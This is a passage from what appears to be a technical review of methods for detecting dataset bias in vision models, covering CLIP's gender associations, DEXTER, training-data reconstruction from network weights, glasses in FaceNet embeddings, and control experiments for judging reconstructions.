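| A construction worker at a bustling construction site | 1 |
| A mechanic in the busy auto repair shop | 3 |

When a caption specified a gender, the labels matched it for at least 98 of the 100 images. The second model labelled all the images for a male nurse "man", so it was not simply inferring gender from the profession. It could still have done so for ambiguous figures.

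The search produced men for both criminals and successful students, so the captions about status do not reveal an association between gender and status. These results suggest that the search produces a man unless something in the caption points to a woman. The captions about professions are better evidence of an association, because the results differ sharply from one profession to another.

These figures do not measure how strong the associations are. Each search maximizes a score, so even a slight preference for men could make nearly all the mechanics male. Kazemi and colleagues also caution that CLIP does not normally generate images, and that the associations they found may not appear in ordinary use.

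In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), researchers trained a simple classifier to predict gender from CLIP's representations of celebrity faces, and used a sparse autoencoder to split those representations into concepts. Strengthening the "bearded" concept moved the prediction towards male, strengthening "blonde" moved it towards female, and strengthening "glasses" moved it modestly towards male.

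The training data for the original CLIP are secret, so Kazemi and colleagues could not trace the gender associations to them. In another experiment, they compared models trained on different data by generating images from the names of nine celebrities and running them through a safety filter. On average, the filter flagged 43 of every 100 images from the original CLIP as sexually explicit or otherwise unsuitable, compared with 14 and 25 for two models of the same design trained on public collections. The differences suggest that the training data matter, although the developers may also have trained the models differently in other ways.

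### DEXTER

Kazemi and colleagues' search can change every pixel, which often produces strange images. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, search for words instead and leave the drawing to an image generator. Their program starts with a sentence that begins "a picture of a" and contains one or more blanks. It then repeats four steps:

1. BERT, an existing language model trained to fill in missing words, chooses a word for each blank. A short list of adjustable numbers in front of the sentence steers the choice.
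2. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, turns the sentence into an image.
3. The classifier under study computes the probability n of the target class, and the program computes the loss −log n, which falls as n rises.
4. The program passes the gradient back through the classifier, the generator and BERT, and changes only the adjustable numbers.

The gradient is very weak after passing through so many stages, so the program also records which word has given the lowest average loss in each blank and rewards BERT for choosing it again. With this reward, the classifier recognised the target class in 75% of the images made from the final sentences, compared with 12% without it.

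Those percentages come from 30 ImageNet classes, with 100 images for each. According to earlier annotations, the five most important features were all spurious for half the classes and all genuine parts of the object for the other half. The table shows how often the classifier assigned the image to the target class. DiffExplainer is an earlier method that adjusts the generator's input directly instead of choosing words.

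| Source of the sentence | Spurious features | Genuine features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 43% | 86% |
| ChatGPT's description of the class | 41% | 79% |
| DiffExplainer | 33% | 48% |
| DEXTER | 63% | 88% |

DEXTER's advantage over the class name comes almost entirely from classes with spurious features. This makes sense if those classes depend on surroundings that the generator would not draw when given only the name. However, results varied widely between classes.

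#### Finding neglected groups

Carnemolla and colleagues also tested DEXTER on two collections with known biases. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. For a classifier trained on these images, DEXTER found the words "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds, and "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds. All eight describe backgrounds rather than birds. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, few of the blonde people are men, and the words DEXTER found for "blonde" included "woman" and "girl".

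The researchers used the words to sort the images into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and then trained a new classifier with extra emphasis on the group it handled worst. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 62.6% with ordinary training to 90.5% for Waterbirds, and from 47.7% to 91.3% for CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about five percentage points for Waterbirds and about three for CelebA. The best competing method reached 92.4% on the worst group in Waterbirds and 90.4% in CelebA. DEXTER finds the words without training images, but sorting and retraining require them.

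#### Written bias reports

DEXTER can also produce a written report on a class. It collects 50 generated images that the classifier assigns to that class, and a version of ChatGPT describes each one in a sentence. A second copy writes the report from these descriptions and must end it with a verdict on whether the class is biased.

To test the reports, the researchers trained two classifiers to distinguish people aged 20 to 29 from people aged 50 to 59. One learned from equal numbers of men and women. The other learned from data in which men were overrepresented among the younger people and women among the older. People who read the reports rated them 4.0 out of 5 on average, and a language model rated them 4.5.

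The raters already knew whether the data had a gender bias, so they were judging whether a report fitted a known answer. The reports are less precise than the ratings suggest. For the younger class of the biased classifier, the report mentioned men only as a "slight focus", after concerns about skin tone and facial features, though nobody had planted a bias in either. An investigator who didn't know the answer could easily have pursued those concerns instead.

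The researchers also compared the reports with others written from real training images. The similarity averaged 0.90 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Reports that follow the same template about the same age group would probably score fairly high anyway.

The researchers also took the most prominent visual cue from each of the 30 ImageNet reports and added it to a plain Stable Diffusion prompt with the class name. The share of images that the classifier assigned to the class rose from 65% to 81%. It rose for 20 classes, stayed at 100% for seven and fell for three. The only large fall was for "rifle", where the report had named people in dark clothing. The cues usually raise the class score, but some may have worked by helping Stable Diffusion draw the object itself. For example, "space bar" rose from 6% to 57%, and without the cue Stable Diffusion may well have drawn a place that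 serves drinks instead of a keyboard key.

Comparing several classifiers can suggest where a bias comes from. DEXTER labeled "baseball player" as biased in all four ImageNet classifiers tested, which Carnemolla and colleagues take to suggest a bias in the data. It labeled "jeep" as biased in an ordinary ResNet50 but not in an adversarially trained one. However, Stable Diffusion generated all the pictures, so a bias that appears in every classifier could also come from the generator.

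### Training examples from the weights

Activation maximisation rarely returns an actual training image. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered dozens of recognisable ones from a network's parameters alone. Their method relies on a theorem about networks with two classes. If the network has a suitable design and training continues long enough after every example is correct, the parameters θ approach a direction in which, after rescaling,

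θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its label (1 or −1), and Φ is the network's single output. The gradient ∇Φ gives the effect of each parameter on that output. The weights λᵢ are never negative and are zero for every image except those closest to the boundary between the classes, so the trained parameters are a weighted sum of contributions from those images.

Haim and colleagues work backwards from this equation. Their program starts with random images, twice as many as the network was trained on, and a random weight for each. It adjusts both until the sum comes close to θ, penalising negative weights and pixel values outside the permitted range. For a network trained on 500 small CIFAR-10 photographs, the 1,000 candidate images contain about 3.1 million unknown pixel values, and each of the network's roughly 4.1 million parameters gives one equation. With more equations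 than unknowns, there seemed to be a reasonable chance of finding the real images.

The best photographs and handwritten digits recovered from the networks' weights closely resembled training images, apart from some noise. Maximising or minimising the same networks' outputs produced only blurry pictures of a typical class member. In a simpler test with 20 training points in a plane, using the weights recovered all 20 points, while maximising the output found seven. But many of the recovered candidates were noise, and the researchers identified the successes by comparing them with the real training images.

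#### Other data that fit equally well

The search can go wrong because different training images can produce the same parameters. Suppose that images have two pixels and that a network's output is θ · x, so its gradient with respect to θ is x. Training on (1, 0) with label 1 and (0, 1) with label −1 gives θ = (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1). Training on (2, 1) and (1, 2) with the same labels gives the same θ. Both images in the second pair are brighter, but the difference between them is unchanged, so we cannot tell from θ which pair the network learned from.

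*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proved that larger networks have similar ambiguities. Merging two training images into a weighted average, or splitting one into two, still satisfies the equation if the active units and the class stay the same. For two-layer networks whose training images do not vary in every possible direction, collections arbitrarily far from the real one also satisfy the equation.

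Their experiments support this. Searches that began at different distances from the real data matched the parameters about equally well but recovered the data with very different accuracy. When the researchers shifted the pixel values of CIFAR-10 photographs before training, the search began in the wrong range and returned blends of several photographs. A larger shift made it fail completely. An investigator who recovers an image of an object against a background therefore cannot be sure that the two appeared together in a training photograph. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) still treats it as an open question why the search finds the true data at all.

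### Judging a network by its recovered examples

In *Revealing Model Biases*, Mehmanchi, Nouri and Sabokrou (2023) used Haim and colleagues' method to look for bias. They reasoned that the intended objects should appear clearly in the recovered images if the network has learned to recognise them, and poorly if it has relied on something simpler.

The researchers tested this with three image collections, each reduced to two classes: odd and even handwritten digits, vehicles and animals from CIFAR-10, and food and animals from Tiny ImageNet. To plant a bias, they added a small square to every training image. In CIFAR-10, the square was black for vehicles and white for animals. In the easiest version, it was always in the top left corner. In harder versions, each class had three or five possible positions for the square. They then averaged the similarity between the ten best recovered images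 and their originals, using a measure called SSIM, which is 1 for identical images.

In CIFAR-10, the easy square led to poor recovered images and the lowest test accuracy. With the harder squares, both measures were better than for a network trained on clean images. The results for Tiny ImageNet were less clear:

| Training images | Test accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 69.2% | 0.680 |
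| Square always in the corner | 65.0% | 0.635 |
| Square in one of five positions | 68.2% | 0.698 |

The third network was slightly less accurate than the first but had a higher similarity score. Mehmanchi and colleagues think the score was higher because the squares were easy to recover. A planted bias can therefore make a network look better by this measure.

In another experiment, the researchers lowered the contrast of all vehicles and raised that of all animals. The recovered objects were clear, with a similarity of 0.577, and the network classified 69.1% of ordinary test images correctly. The researchers concluded that the network had learned the main objects. However, it could have learned the contrast as well, and a score based on how clearly the objects appear would not detect that.

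The score also failed for handwritten digits. A network that classified 89.8% of test images correctly had a similarity of only 0.186, because the search recovered the digits but not the plain background that fills most of each image. Mehmanchi and colleagues recommend inspecting the images in such cases.

All the networks with planted biases were trained on only 100 images. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extends recovery to more than two classes and other loss functions, but only on images up to 32 by 32 pixels. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), such methods work only with training sets of up to a few thousand examples and mostly with simple, fully connected networks. The similarity score also requires the original training images, or at least those near the boundary, and someone who has them can look for squares in them directly.

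## The case of glasses in a face recognition network

FaceNet, a face recognition network from 2015, turns a photograph of a face into an embedding, a list of numbers. A program then decides whether two photographs show the same person by measuring the distance between their embeddings. Ideally, the network would discard anything that can differ between two photographs of one person, such as head direction, expression, or glasses.

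Rombach and colleagues studied a copy of FaceNet that other developers had trained on VGGFace2, a collection of 3.3 million photographs of about 9,100 people. They found that the network retained information about glasses at every depth they examined, and concluded that it uses glasses to identify people. This is the clearest case so far of reconstructions from several depths revealing a suspected bias.

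### Faces sampled from each layer

The researchers used their invertible network to sample faces from several layers, from an early convolution to the 512-dimensional embedding. For each of 100 photographs, they drew 250 samples per layer, for a total of 25,000 faces per layer. They trained the sampler on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, rather than on FaceNet's training photographs.

To summarise the samples x₁, …, x₂₅₀ from one representation, they computed a mean image m and a variance image s², pixel by pixel:

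m = (1/250) Σ xₖ

s² = (1/250) Σ (xₖ − m)²

Suppose that skin has a brightness of 1 and the frame of a pair of glasses has a brightness of 0. A pixel on the frame then has these values:

| Samples with glasses | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 |

A dark frame appears in the mean image only if most of the samples have glasses in nearly the same place. The variance image is harder to interpret, because the variance is the same whether 90% or 10% of the samples have glasses. A frame that shifts by a pixel or two between samples also leaves an outline in the variance image, even if every sample has glasses.

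Averaged over the whole image, the variance grew roughly exponentially with depth, which suggests that FaceNet discards most information in its deepest layers. The direction of the head varied more with depth, as it should in a network that identifies people, but the glasses remained visible in the mean and variance images at every layer. Their persistence can't be explained by the layers keeping everything, because the layers increasingly lost information about pose.

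This evidence is visual. Rombach and colleagues do not report how many of the 100 people wore glasses, or what share of the samples still showed glasses.

### Swapping one attribute at a time

A second experiment tested how strongly FaceNet's output responds to glasses. As with the coloured digits, the researchers trained a second invertible network to split the autoencoder's code into groups of numbers, this time with one group for each of six facial attributes and one for everything else.

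To change an attribute, the program replaces that group with the corresponding group from a random photograph that differs in the attribute. It then turns the code back into an image x* and measures how far the embedding has moved from that of the original photograph x, ‖f(x) − f(x*)‖. Rombach and colleagues give these averages:

| Attribute replaced | Mean distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
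| Gender | 1.061 | 0.030 |
| Glasses | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Age | 0.874 | 0.053 |
| Hair colour | 0.872 | 0.048 |
| Smile | 0.833 | 0.034 |
| Beard | 0.803 | 0.041 |

A large distance for gender is reasonable because a face of a different gender usually belongs to a different person. Glasses moved the embedding almost as far, and clearly further than age did.

These distances include an error unrelated to the attributes, because the program compares an original photograph with an image that has passed through the autoencoder, which inevitably alters the face. The researchers give no distance for a face that went through the autoencoder with no attribute replaced. The error may be large, since the average distance for beards is 0.803 even though replacing the beard group had no effect on women's faces in their examples.

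Suppose the autoencoder alone moves the embedding by 0.75, at right angles to the movement caused by the swap. Glasses then account for √(1.000² − 0.75²) = 0.66 and beards for √(0.803² − 0.75²) = 0.29. Without any autoencoder error, the figures would be 1.000 and 0.803. Measuring this error would not change the order of the attributes, but it could show that glasses matter less in absolute terms and more relative to beards.

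The swaps also change features other than the one being replaced. Replacing gender altered hair length, and replacing age made the hair thin and white. Replacing glasses may likewise add other features that tend to appear with glasses in celebrity photographs.

### The four steps applied to FaceNet

The paper's evidence is uneven across the four steps from a picture to a bias in the training data.

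1. The picture shows what the representation holds. The mean and variance images support this. Most celebrities in photographs wear no glasses, so a sampler that ignored the representation would seldom draw them. It could still have learned to add glasses to faces that resemble habitual wearers, even if the representation specified only the face.

2. The network uses it. The swap test supports this, because the distance between embeddings is what decides a match. But Rombach and colleagues did not measure recognition errors after people put on glasses. They say only that the distances suggest such a failure. Whether a movement of 1.000 would cause one depends on the largest distance that a program accepts as a match, which they do not give.

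3. The network learned it from the data. The paper contains no evidence for this step. The researchers neither counted glasses in VGGFace2 nor compared FaceNet with a network trained on other photographs, and they describe the finding as a bias of the model. One of their other experiments points to a different explanation. When they gave FaceNet pictures of animals, which it had never been trained on, its layers roughly preserved the animals' appearance until the final embedding, and to some extent even there. The network may therefore keep many visible details that its training never rewarded.

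4. Someone would notice it unprompted. Rombach and colleagues call the result surprising, so they were probably not looking for it. They did not test whether other people would notice the glasses. Researchers in face recognition also had reason to suspect glasses already, because Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Face Synthesis for Eyeglass-Robust Face Recognition*, had measured the errors that glasses cause.

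### Reading glasses from an embedding

A method that produces no pictures also supports the first step. In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to predict 113 attributes from embeddings alone. On photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, it detected glasses with a balanced accuracy of 97.3% from the embeddings of a version of FaceNet and 90.6% from those of ArcFace, a newer network. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to faces with and without glasses, so guessing would score 50%.

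Nobody appeared in both the training and the test photographs, so the classifier could not succeed by memorising which people wear glasses. However, the researchers had discarded about half of this collection's labels as unreliable, which probably removed some of the harder cases.

Glasses stood out in FaceNet's samples, but an embedding also contains information about many other features that a person can change in a day. The classifier could accurately predict up to 74 of the attributes, and hairstyles, beards and make-up were among the easiest.

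### Recognition errors with glasses

Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics*, measured the errors of the same two networks. They set each network to accept one in 1,000 pairs of different people as a match, then counted how often it rejected two photographs of the same person.

| Network | Photographs with glasses | Photographs without glasses |
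|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 43.15% | 29.16% |
| ArcFace | 9.13% | 6.45% |

Random groups of the same sizes had nearly equal error rates, so the smaller number of photographs with glasses does not explain the difference. This FaceNet was trained on a different dataset, MS1M, so the problem is not confined to the one Rombach and colleagues examined.

But these figures compare photographs with glasses to each other, and do not show what happens when someone puts glasses on. Differences between groups can also come from the kind of photograph. FaceNet's error rate was 19.72% for people wearing a necktie and 41.03% for people without one, although a tie provides no information about a face. The researchers suggest that people in ties are often public figures, photographed from the front in good light.

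Guo and colleagues had directly tested how glasses affect face recognition in a network other than FaceNet. They used four photographs of each of 1,710 people, two with glasses and two without. A program compared new photographs with stored ones, at a setting that wrongly matched one in 100,000 pairs of different people.

| Where people wore glasses | Correct pairs accepted | Right person ranked first |
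|---|---|---|
| In no photographs | 91.49% | 98.48% |
| In all photographs | 86.55% | 96.90% |
| Only in the new photographs | 74.72% | 95.61% |
| In half of the new and half of the stored photographs | 60.25% | 92.31% |

Accuracy fell by about five percentage points when people wore glasses in every photograph, presumably because glasses cover part of the face. It fell by a further twelve points when they wore glasses only in the new photographs. The glasses covered no more of the face than before, so the mismatch between photographs reduced accuracy more than the covering did.

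The mixed case is the hardest, as one would expect if the network treats glasses as part of a person's identity. Such a network places two photographs of the same person farther apart if only one shows glasses, and places photographs of two strangers closer together if both wear them. In the mixed case, a single setting has to handle both problems.

This is the best direct evidence that glasses can cause the failure Rombach and colleagues suspected. How much the failure matters in practice depends on the task, because the network still ranked the right person first 95.61% of the time when only the new photographs had glasses. Guo and colleagues also focused on thick black frames and considered the effect of thin ones tiny.

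Another test removed the glasses digitally. *ByeGlassesGAN* (2020) reports that this brought the embedding closer to that of a real photograph without glasses for 1,335 of the 1,710 people in the same collection. In a mixed test, the share of correct pairs accepted rose from 59.27% to 65.39% at the strictest setting. Lighting and pose probably don't explain these changes, since the rest of the photograph stayed largely the same. The improvement may be smaller than the full effect of glasses, because the program can only estimate what was behind the frames.

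### Glasses in the training photographs

Guo and colleagues also changed the training data. They drew artificial glasses on a copy of each of their five million training photographs, then compared two networks that started from the same parameters and used the same loss. One continued training on the original photographs alone, and the other on both versions.

| Where people wore glasses | Original photographs | With artificial glasses added |
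|---|---|---|
| In no photographs | 91.26% | 91.58% |
| In all photographs | 87.87% | 87.31% |
| Only in the new photographs | 76.86% | 80.40% |
| In half of the new and half of the stored photographs | 65.68% | 79.88% |

The figures are again the shares of correct pairs accepted. The extra photographs made almost no difference when glasses were absent or present throughout, but raised the mixed result by 14 percentage points. Training data can therefore weaken a network's dependence on glasses. But a regularity in the original data may not have created that dependence, since training may also remove a dependence that came from elsewhere.

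The original photographs could have caused the problem in two ways. If some people always wore glasses and others never did, glasses would have helped the network identify them, which is dataset bias in the usual sense. If glasses were simply rare, the network would have had little opportunity to learn to ignore them.

*Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) offers some evidence that existing training sets contain few images of sunglasses, and it reports that adding such images greatly reduces errors. When the researchers added sunglasses to one photograph in each comparison, the similarity scores for pairs showing the same person shifted by 2.67 standard deviations for women and 2.83 for men. Scores for pairs of different people shifted by only 0.30 and 0.44. Sunglasses also hide the eyes, so part of the loss in accuracy would occur even in a network trained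 on many such images.

To find out where FaceNet's dependence came from, researchers could train otherwise identical networks on different photographs, as Serna and colleagues did for classifiers that predict gender. They trained some on 18,000 faces, 90% of them from one ethnic group, and others on equal numbers of faces from three groups. In the biased networks, late layers responded less strongly to the groups with few training images. The researchers had created the imbalance, so they knew it caused the difference.

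An easier check is to count the glasses in VGGFace2. *MAAD-Face* (2020) labels the collection's photographs for glasses, among other attributes, although when human evaluators checked photographs labeled as having glasses, they found glasses in only 80%. The count has to be separate for each person, because the overall share of photographs with glasses doesn't show how much they help identify people. If that share were 10%, glasses would be a useful clue to identity if one person in ten wore them in every photograph, but no clue if everyone wore them in one photograph out of ten.

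## Does the picture show what the representation holds?

A detail in a reconstruction can come from the representation or from the method's prior, and an investigator can't tell which from the picture alone.

### Green grass from grey images

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders on three kinds of greyscale image descriptor, and the decoders often gave grass, trees, sea and sky the right colours. The descriptors contained no colour, so the decoders must have identified grass, for example, from its texture and filled in the colour it had in their training photographs.

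This did not work for everything. Some people stayed grey, presumably because clothes come in many colours and their average is close to grey. A few objects came out in the wrong colour. The decoders for the three descriptors usually agreed on the colours, whether or not the colours were right. Agreement between decoders trained on the same photographs is therefore poor evidence that a detail comes from the representation.

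The green was recoverable from the descriptors in the sense that they identified the grass, and grass is nearly always green. But if someone had painted the lawn red at the same brightness, the descriptors would have been the same and the decoder would still have produced green. To find out whether a representation holds a detail, an investigator therefore has to change that detail in the input.

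### A cow on grass

Suppose that 95% of the cows in a collection of photographs stand on grass and 5% on sand, and that a layer's representation encodes "cow" but nothing about the background. An investigator trains a sampler on the collection, gives it the representation of a photograph of a cow on grass, and draws 100 images. About 95 of them show grass. The usual rule is that features shared by the samples are encoded, so the investigator wrongly concludes that the layer encodes grass.

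The sampler has worked correctly, since 95% of the images that go with "cow" do contain grass. A decoder trained on squared error would be just as misleading, because its background would be a blend of 95% grass and 5% sand, which looks like grass.

*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) measures the strength of such evidence by a likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A sample shows grass with a probability close to 1 if the layer encodes the background, and 0.95 if it does not. The ratio is 1 / 0.95 = 1.05, so an investigator who was 50% confident that the layer encodes the background should become only 51% confident. Five samples that all show grass give a ratio of 1.29, which raises the investigator's confidence from 50% to 56%.

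A real sampler makes enough mistakes to obscure the difference between a layer that holds only "cow" and one that encodes the background. With a perfect sampler, a hundred samples would be enough to distinguish them, because about five would show sand in the first case and none would in the second.

Research that reconstructs images from brain activity has the same problem. According to *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of that field, as the brain signal's influence falls, the output approaches a typical image of the inferred class but still looks realistic.

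### A cow on sand

The remedy is to invert the layer's representation of a photograph of a cow on sand. If the samples show sand, the layer encodes the background, whereas any grass came from the prior. A single sample with sand favors the hypothesis that the layer encodes the background by a likelihood ratio of about 1 / 0.05 = 20, compared with 1.05 for a sample with grass in the original test.

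A layer may also hold a weak clue about the background. Suppose the representation is ten times as common among cows on sand as among cows on grass. The collection has 19 cows on grass for every one on sand, so the combined odds are still 1.9 to 1 for grass, and we would expect 66 of 100 samples to show grass. The table gives the expected number of samples with grass in each case.

| What the layer holds | Photograph of a cow on grass | Photograph of a cow on sand |
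|---|---|---|
| Cow and background | 100 | 0 |
| Cow and a weak clue to the background | 99 | 66 |
| Cow only | 95 | 95 |

An investigator can test whether the layer ignores the background by comparing how often grass returns in samples from the two photographs. The difference is zero only if the layer holds no information about the background. Seeing grass in most samples is not enough to conclude that the layer ignores it.

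Grass can also return because the sampler learned from very few cows on sand and draws them poorly. Bordes and colleagues' sampler had a similar problem with street scenes drawn as flat regions of colour, although the representations contained the necessary information. A negative result is therefore more informative if the sampler can reproduce cows on sand from an early layer, where the background is certainly still present.

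#### Green stop signs and blue buses

In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind with colour instead of background. They compared DETR, a network that locates and labels the objects in a photograph, with ViT, an early vision transformer that classifies whole images. They recoloured individual objects, for example making a stop sign green, a bus blue and a giraffe grey, then used decoders to rebuild the images from several depths in the networks.

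DETR consists of a convolutional network followed by two transformer stages. The false colours remained after the convolutional network, faded or disappeared in the first transformer stage, and were almost gone after the second. By then the stop sign and the bus were red and the giraffe was yellow. In ViT, the false colours were still visible at the end.

Reconstructions of an ordinary red stop sign would have been red at every stage of both networks, so without the recoloured version, an investigator could easily have concluded that DETR's last stages record the colour of signs.

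Rathjens and colleagues also checked the finding without reconstructions. Recolouring whole images reduced ViT's accuracy but left DETR's performance unchanged, as one would expect if DETR discards colour. The comparison is rough because the two networks perform different tasks and the researchers tested them on different photographs.

Their numerical measure was harder to interpret. They made six recoloured versions of each image and measured how much the reconstructions differed. For DETR, the difference fell up to the first transformer stage, then rose back to the level of the input images at the second, even though the colours had converged. The researchers think distorted shapes caused the rise. A measure of the total difference between pictures can therefore fail to show that a single property has disappeared.

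Some late reconstructions contained things that were not in the photograph. A person with a tie appeared to gain a suit. When the researchers kept only the most likely class and the location of each object DETR had detected, a dark shape resembling a person appeared beside a horse. The researchers suggest that DETR has learned which things tend to occur together. But the decoders were also trained on everyday scenes, so they could equally have added the suit and the dark shape.

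### Glasses and identity

Glasses are a harder case than grass because they may be predictable from a person's identity, which a face recognition network is supposed to encode. Suppose an embedding identified a person perfectly and held nothing else. If that person wears glasses in 95% of photographs, a sampler that has learned this will draw glasses in 95% of its samples. The glasses would look like a fault in the network, even though the embedding held only the person's identity.

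The design of the sampler that Rombach and colleagues used on FaceNet allows this error. They wanted only images that both fit a representation and are likely given the autoencoder's training photographs. This excludes unnatural images, but it also adds whatever those photographs have in common to the sampled images.

The equivalent of the cow on sand is a photograph of someone who usually wears glasses but has taken them off, or who never wears them but has a pair on. The samples will match the photograph if the embedding encodes glasses, and the person's habits if the glasses come from the prior. Guo and colleagues' collection suits this test because it shows every person both with and without glasses. Rombach and colleagues' swap experiment gives only a partial answer, because the swaps may have changed other features too.

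### Images made to excite a unit

Activation maximisation has a related problem, which is that an image made from noise may excite a unit in a way that photographs never do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested for this by comparing how a network processes the two kinds of image. If an image made for the class "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

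The researchers used Inception-V1, a convolutional classifier, and made images for units in its last layer, each of which corresponds to a known class. For every layer, they ranked the units from least to most active for each image, then measured how similar the rankings were between pairs of images. They rescaled the results so that 0 was the typical similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 was the similarity between photographs of the same class.

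The synthetic images scored close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network, meaning that an image made for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. Low scores in the earliest layers alone would be harmless, since a useful image of a cat could have unusual colours or edges, but the low scores extended to layers that other researchers had described as responding to parts of objects.

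Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether any unfamiliar image would fail this test by repeating the comparison with photographs from two other collections, one of which contained no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class from these collections were much more similar to each other than the synthetic images were to ordinary photographs. An ordinary change of image collection is therefore not enough to explain the result.

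This makes a synthetic image weaker evidence that the network will show the same bias on photographs. The arms in Google's synthetic images of dumbbells raised the images' scores for that class, but they may have done so partly through units that photographs of arms hardly activate.

#### When such images can be relied on

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what anyone could learn from activation maximisation if it worked perfectly. Let f(x) be a unit's output for an image x. A perfect method would return the images with the highest and lowest outputs, along with those two values. The aim is to predict f(x) for other images.

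One can always guess the midpoint between the two values, which is never wrong by more than half the range:

|f(x) − (f_max + f_min) / 2| ≤ (f_max − f_min) / 2

The researchers proved that no method of using the two images can guarantee anything better for neural networks in general. For every unit, another possible unit has the same two images and values, but the prediction for it is wrong by at least half the range on some input. This is true even if the output can only rise as the input rises.

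A simple case shows why. Suppose that the output of two units depends only on how much of the picture is grass.

| Share of the picture that is grass | Output of unit A | Output of unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Both units give their highest output for a picture full of grass and their lowest for a picture without grass, so those two pictures are not enough to tell the units apart. For a picture that is half grass, A outputs 0 and B outputs 1, so any prediction based on the two pictures is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the units. The two pictures are not even enough to predict whether the output will be nearer the maximum or the minimum.

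Full guarantees exist only for very simple functions, such as a constant or a straight-line function of one number. Knowing that the output changes slowly enough from image to image at least lets one predict whether it will be nearer the maximum or the minimum.

The theorem concerns the worst case and does not imply that these images usually mislead. Geirhos and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which people who had seen a unit's synthetic images could tell better than chance which of two photographs excited the unit more, although real photographs helped them more. It is not yet known how often ordinary training produces misleading images. But someone with access to a network can alter it so that the images show arbitrary content while its classifications hardly change.

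Geirhos and colleagues point out that their layer-by-layer check can miss dataset bias. Suppose that all the cows in the training data stand on grass and that a unit responds only to grass. An image made for that unit might show a realistic cow on grass. The network would process it like a photograph, so it would pass the check, and the investigator would have no warning that the unit ignores the cow. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to generate ideas rather than to confirm them, and always alongside real photographs.

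### Re-encoding the reconstruction

A practical control is to pass the reconstruction x̂ back through the network and measure how close Φ(x̂) is to the original representation z. A large difference means the picture contains something that conflicts with z or lacks something z requires. This check is especially useful for samplers like that of Rombach and colleagues, which are trained without this comparison.

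A close match doesn't prove that the layer holds every detail in the picture. If a layer holds only "cow", a cow on grass and a cow in a car park both match perfectly. Re-encoding the picture detects only details that contradict the representation, so it misses those the representation leaves open, such as the grass.

An investigator can test whether the representation holds a particular detail by changing that detail in the reconstruction and re-encoding the result. In the three-number example, where z = 0.7s + 0.3g, a reconstruction with shape s = 1.21, background g = 0.52 and lighting r = 0.60 has a representation of 1.00. Reversing the sign of r leaves it at 1.00, so lighting does not affect the layer. Reversing the sign of g lowers it to 0.69, so the layer responds to background. With a face, the investigator would remove the glasses from the reconstruction and see whether the representation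 changes. The edit has to be clean, since the network may respond to traces of retouching.

Kamitani and Shirakawa warn against judging a reconstruction in the same feature space that the method used to make it. In their group's reanalysis of a brain activity study, pictures rebuilt from estimated CLIP features differed substantially from the images people had viewed. Comparing CLIP features still identified the right image over a wrong one about 75% of the time, while comparing pixels gave a result close to the 50% expected by chance.

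Using re-encoding to show that a reconstruction resembles the original is circular in this way, but re-encoding is a fair test of whether the reconstruction is a pre-image. Feather and colleagues' metamers passed that test and still looked like noise to people.

### Shuffled representations

Another control is to remove the information from the representation and check whether convincing pictures still appear. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) did this in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* with a method that uses a text-to-image generator to turn brain scans into pictures. They shuffled the values of each measurement across the scans, so the resulting combinations no longer corresponded to any image a person had viewed.

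The method's developers had generated five pictures for each scan and presented the one most similar to the original image. When Shirakawa and colleagues did the same with the shuffled data, they still got convincing results. Selection explains much of this. If each picture has a 20% chance of looking right by accident, the best of five will look right 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). An investigator who draws several samples and shows the one with the clearest glasses makes the same mistake.

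Shirakawa and colleagues also tested this method and a similar one on scans of people viewing simple geometric shapes. The reconstructions looked realistic but differed greatly from the shapes.

For a neural network, the corresponding control is to shuffle each unit's values across photographs and decode the result. If glasses appear as often as before, the prior is enough to explain them. Dosovitskiy and Brox did something similar with AlexNet, giving each unit a value drawn at random from those it had taken on 4,096 images. The images decoded from the fully connected layers looked considerably more like photographs than those from the last convolutional layer, which resembled abstract art.

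A shuffled representation is unlike anything the decoder received in training, so a strange picture does not prove the prior is weak. The test is most informative when the suspicious detail appears.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) applied a related control to descriptions of language models' representations, giving the describing model the original text instead of the representation. For some tasks, descriptions of the representations seemed to add nothing to what the model could produce from the text, in which case a correct description is no evidence about what the representation holds.

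#### Choosing the right question

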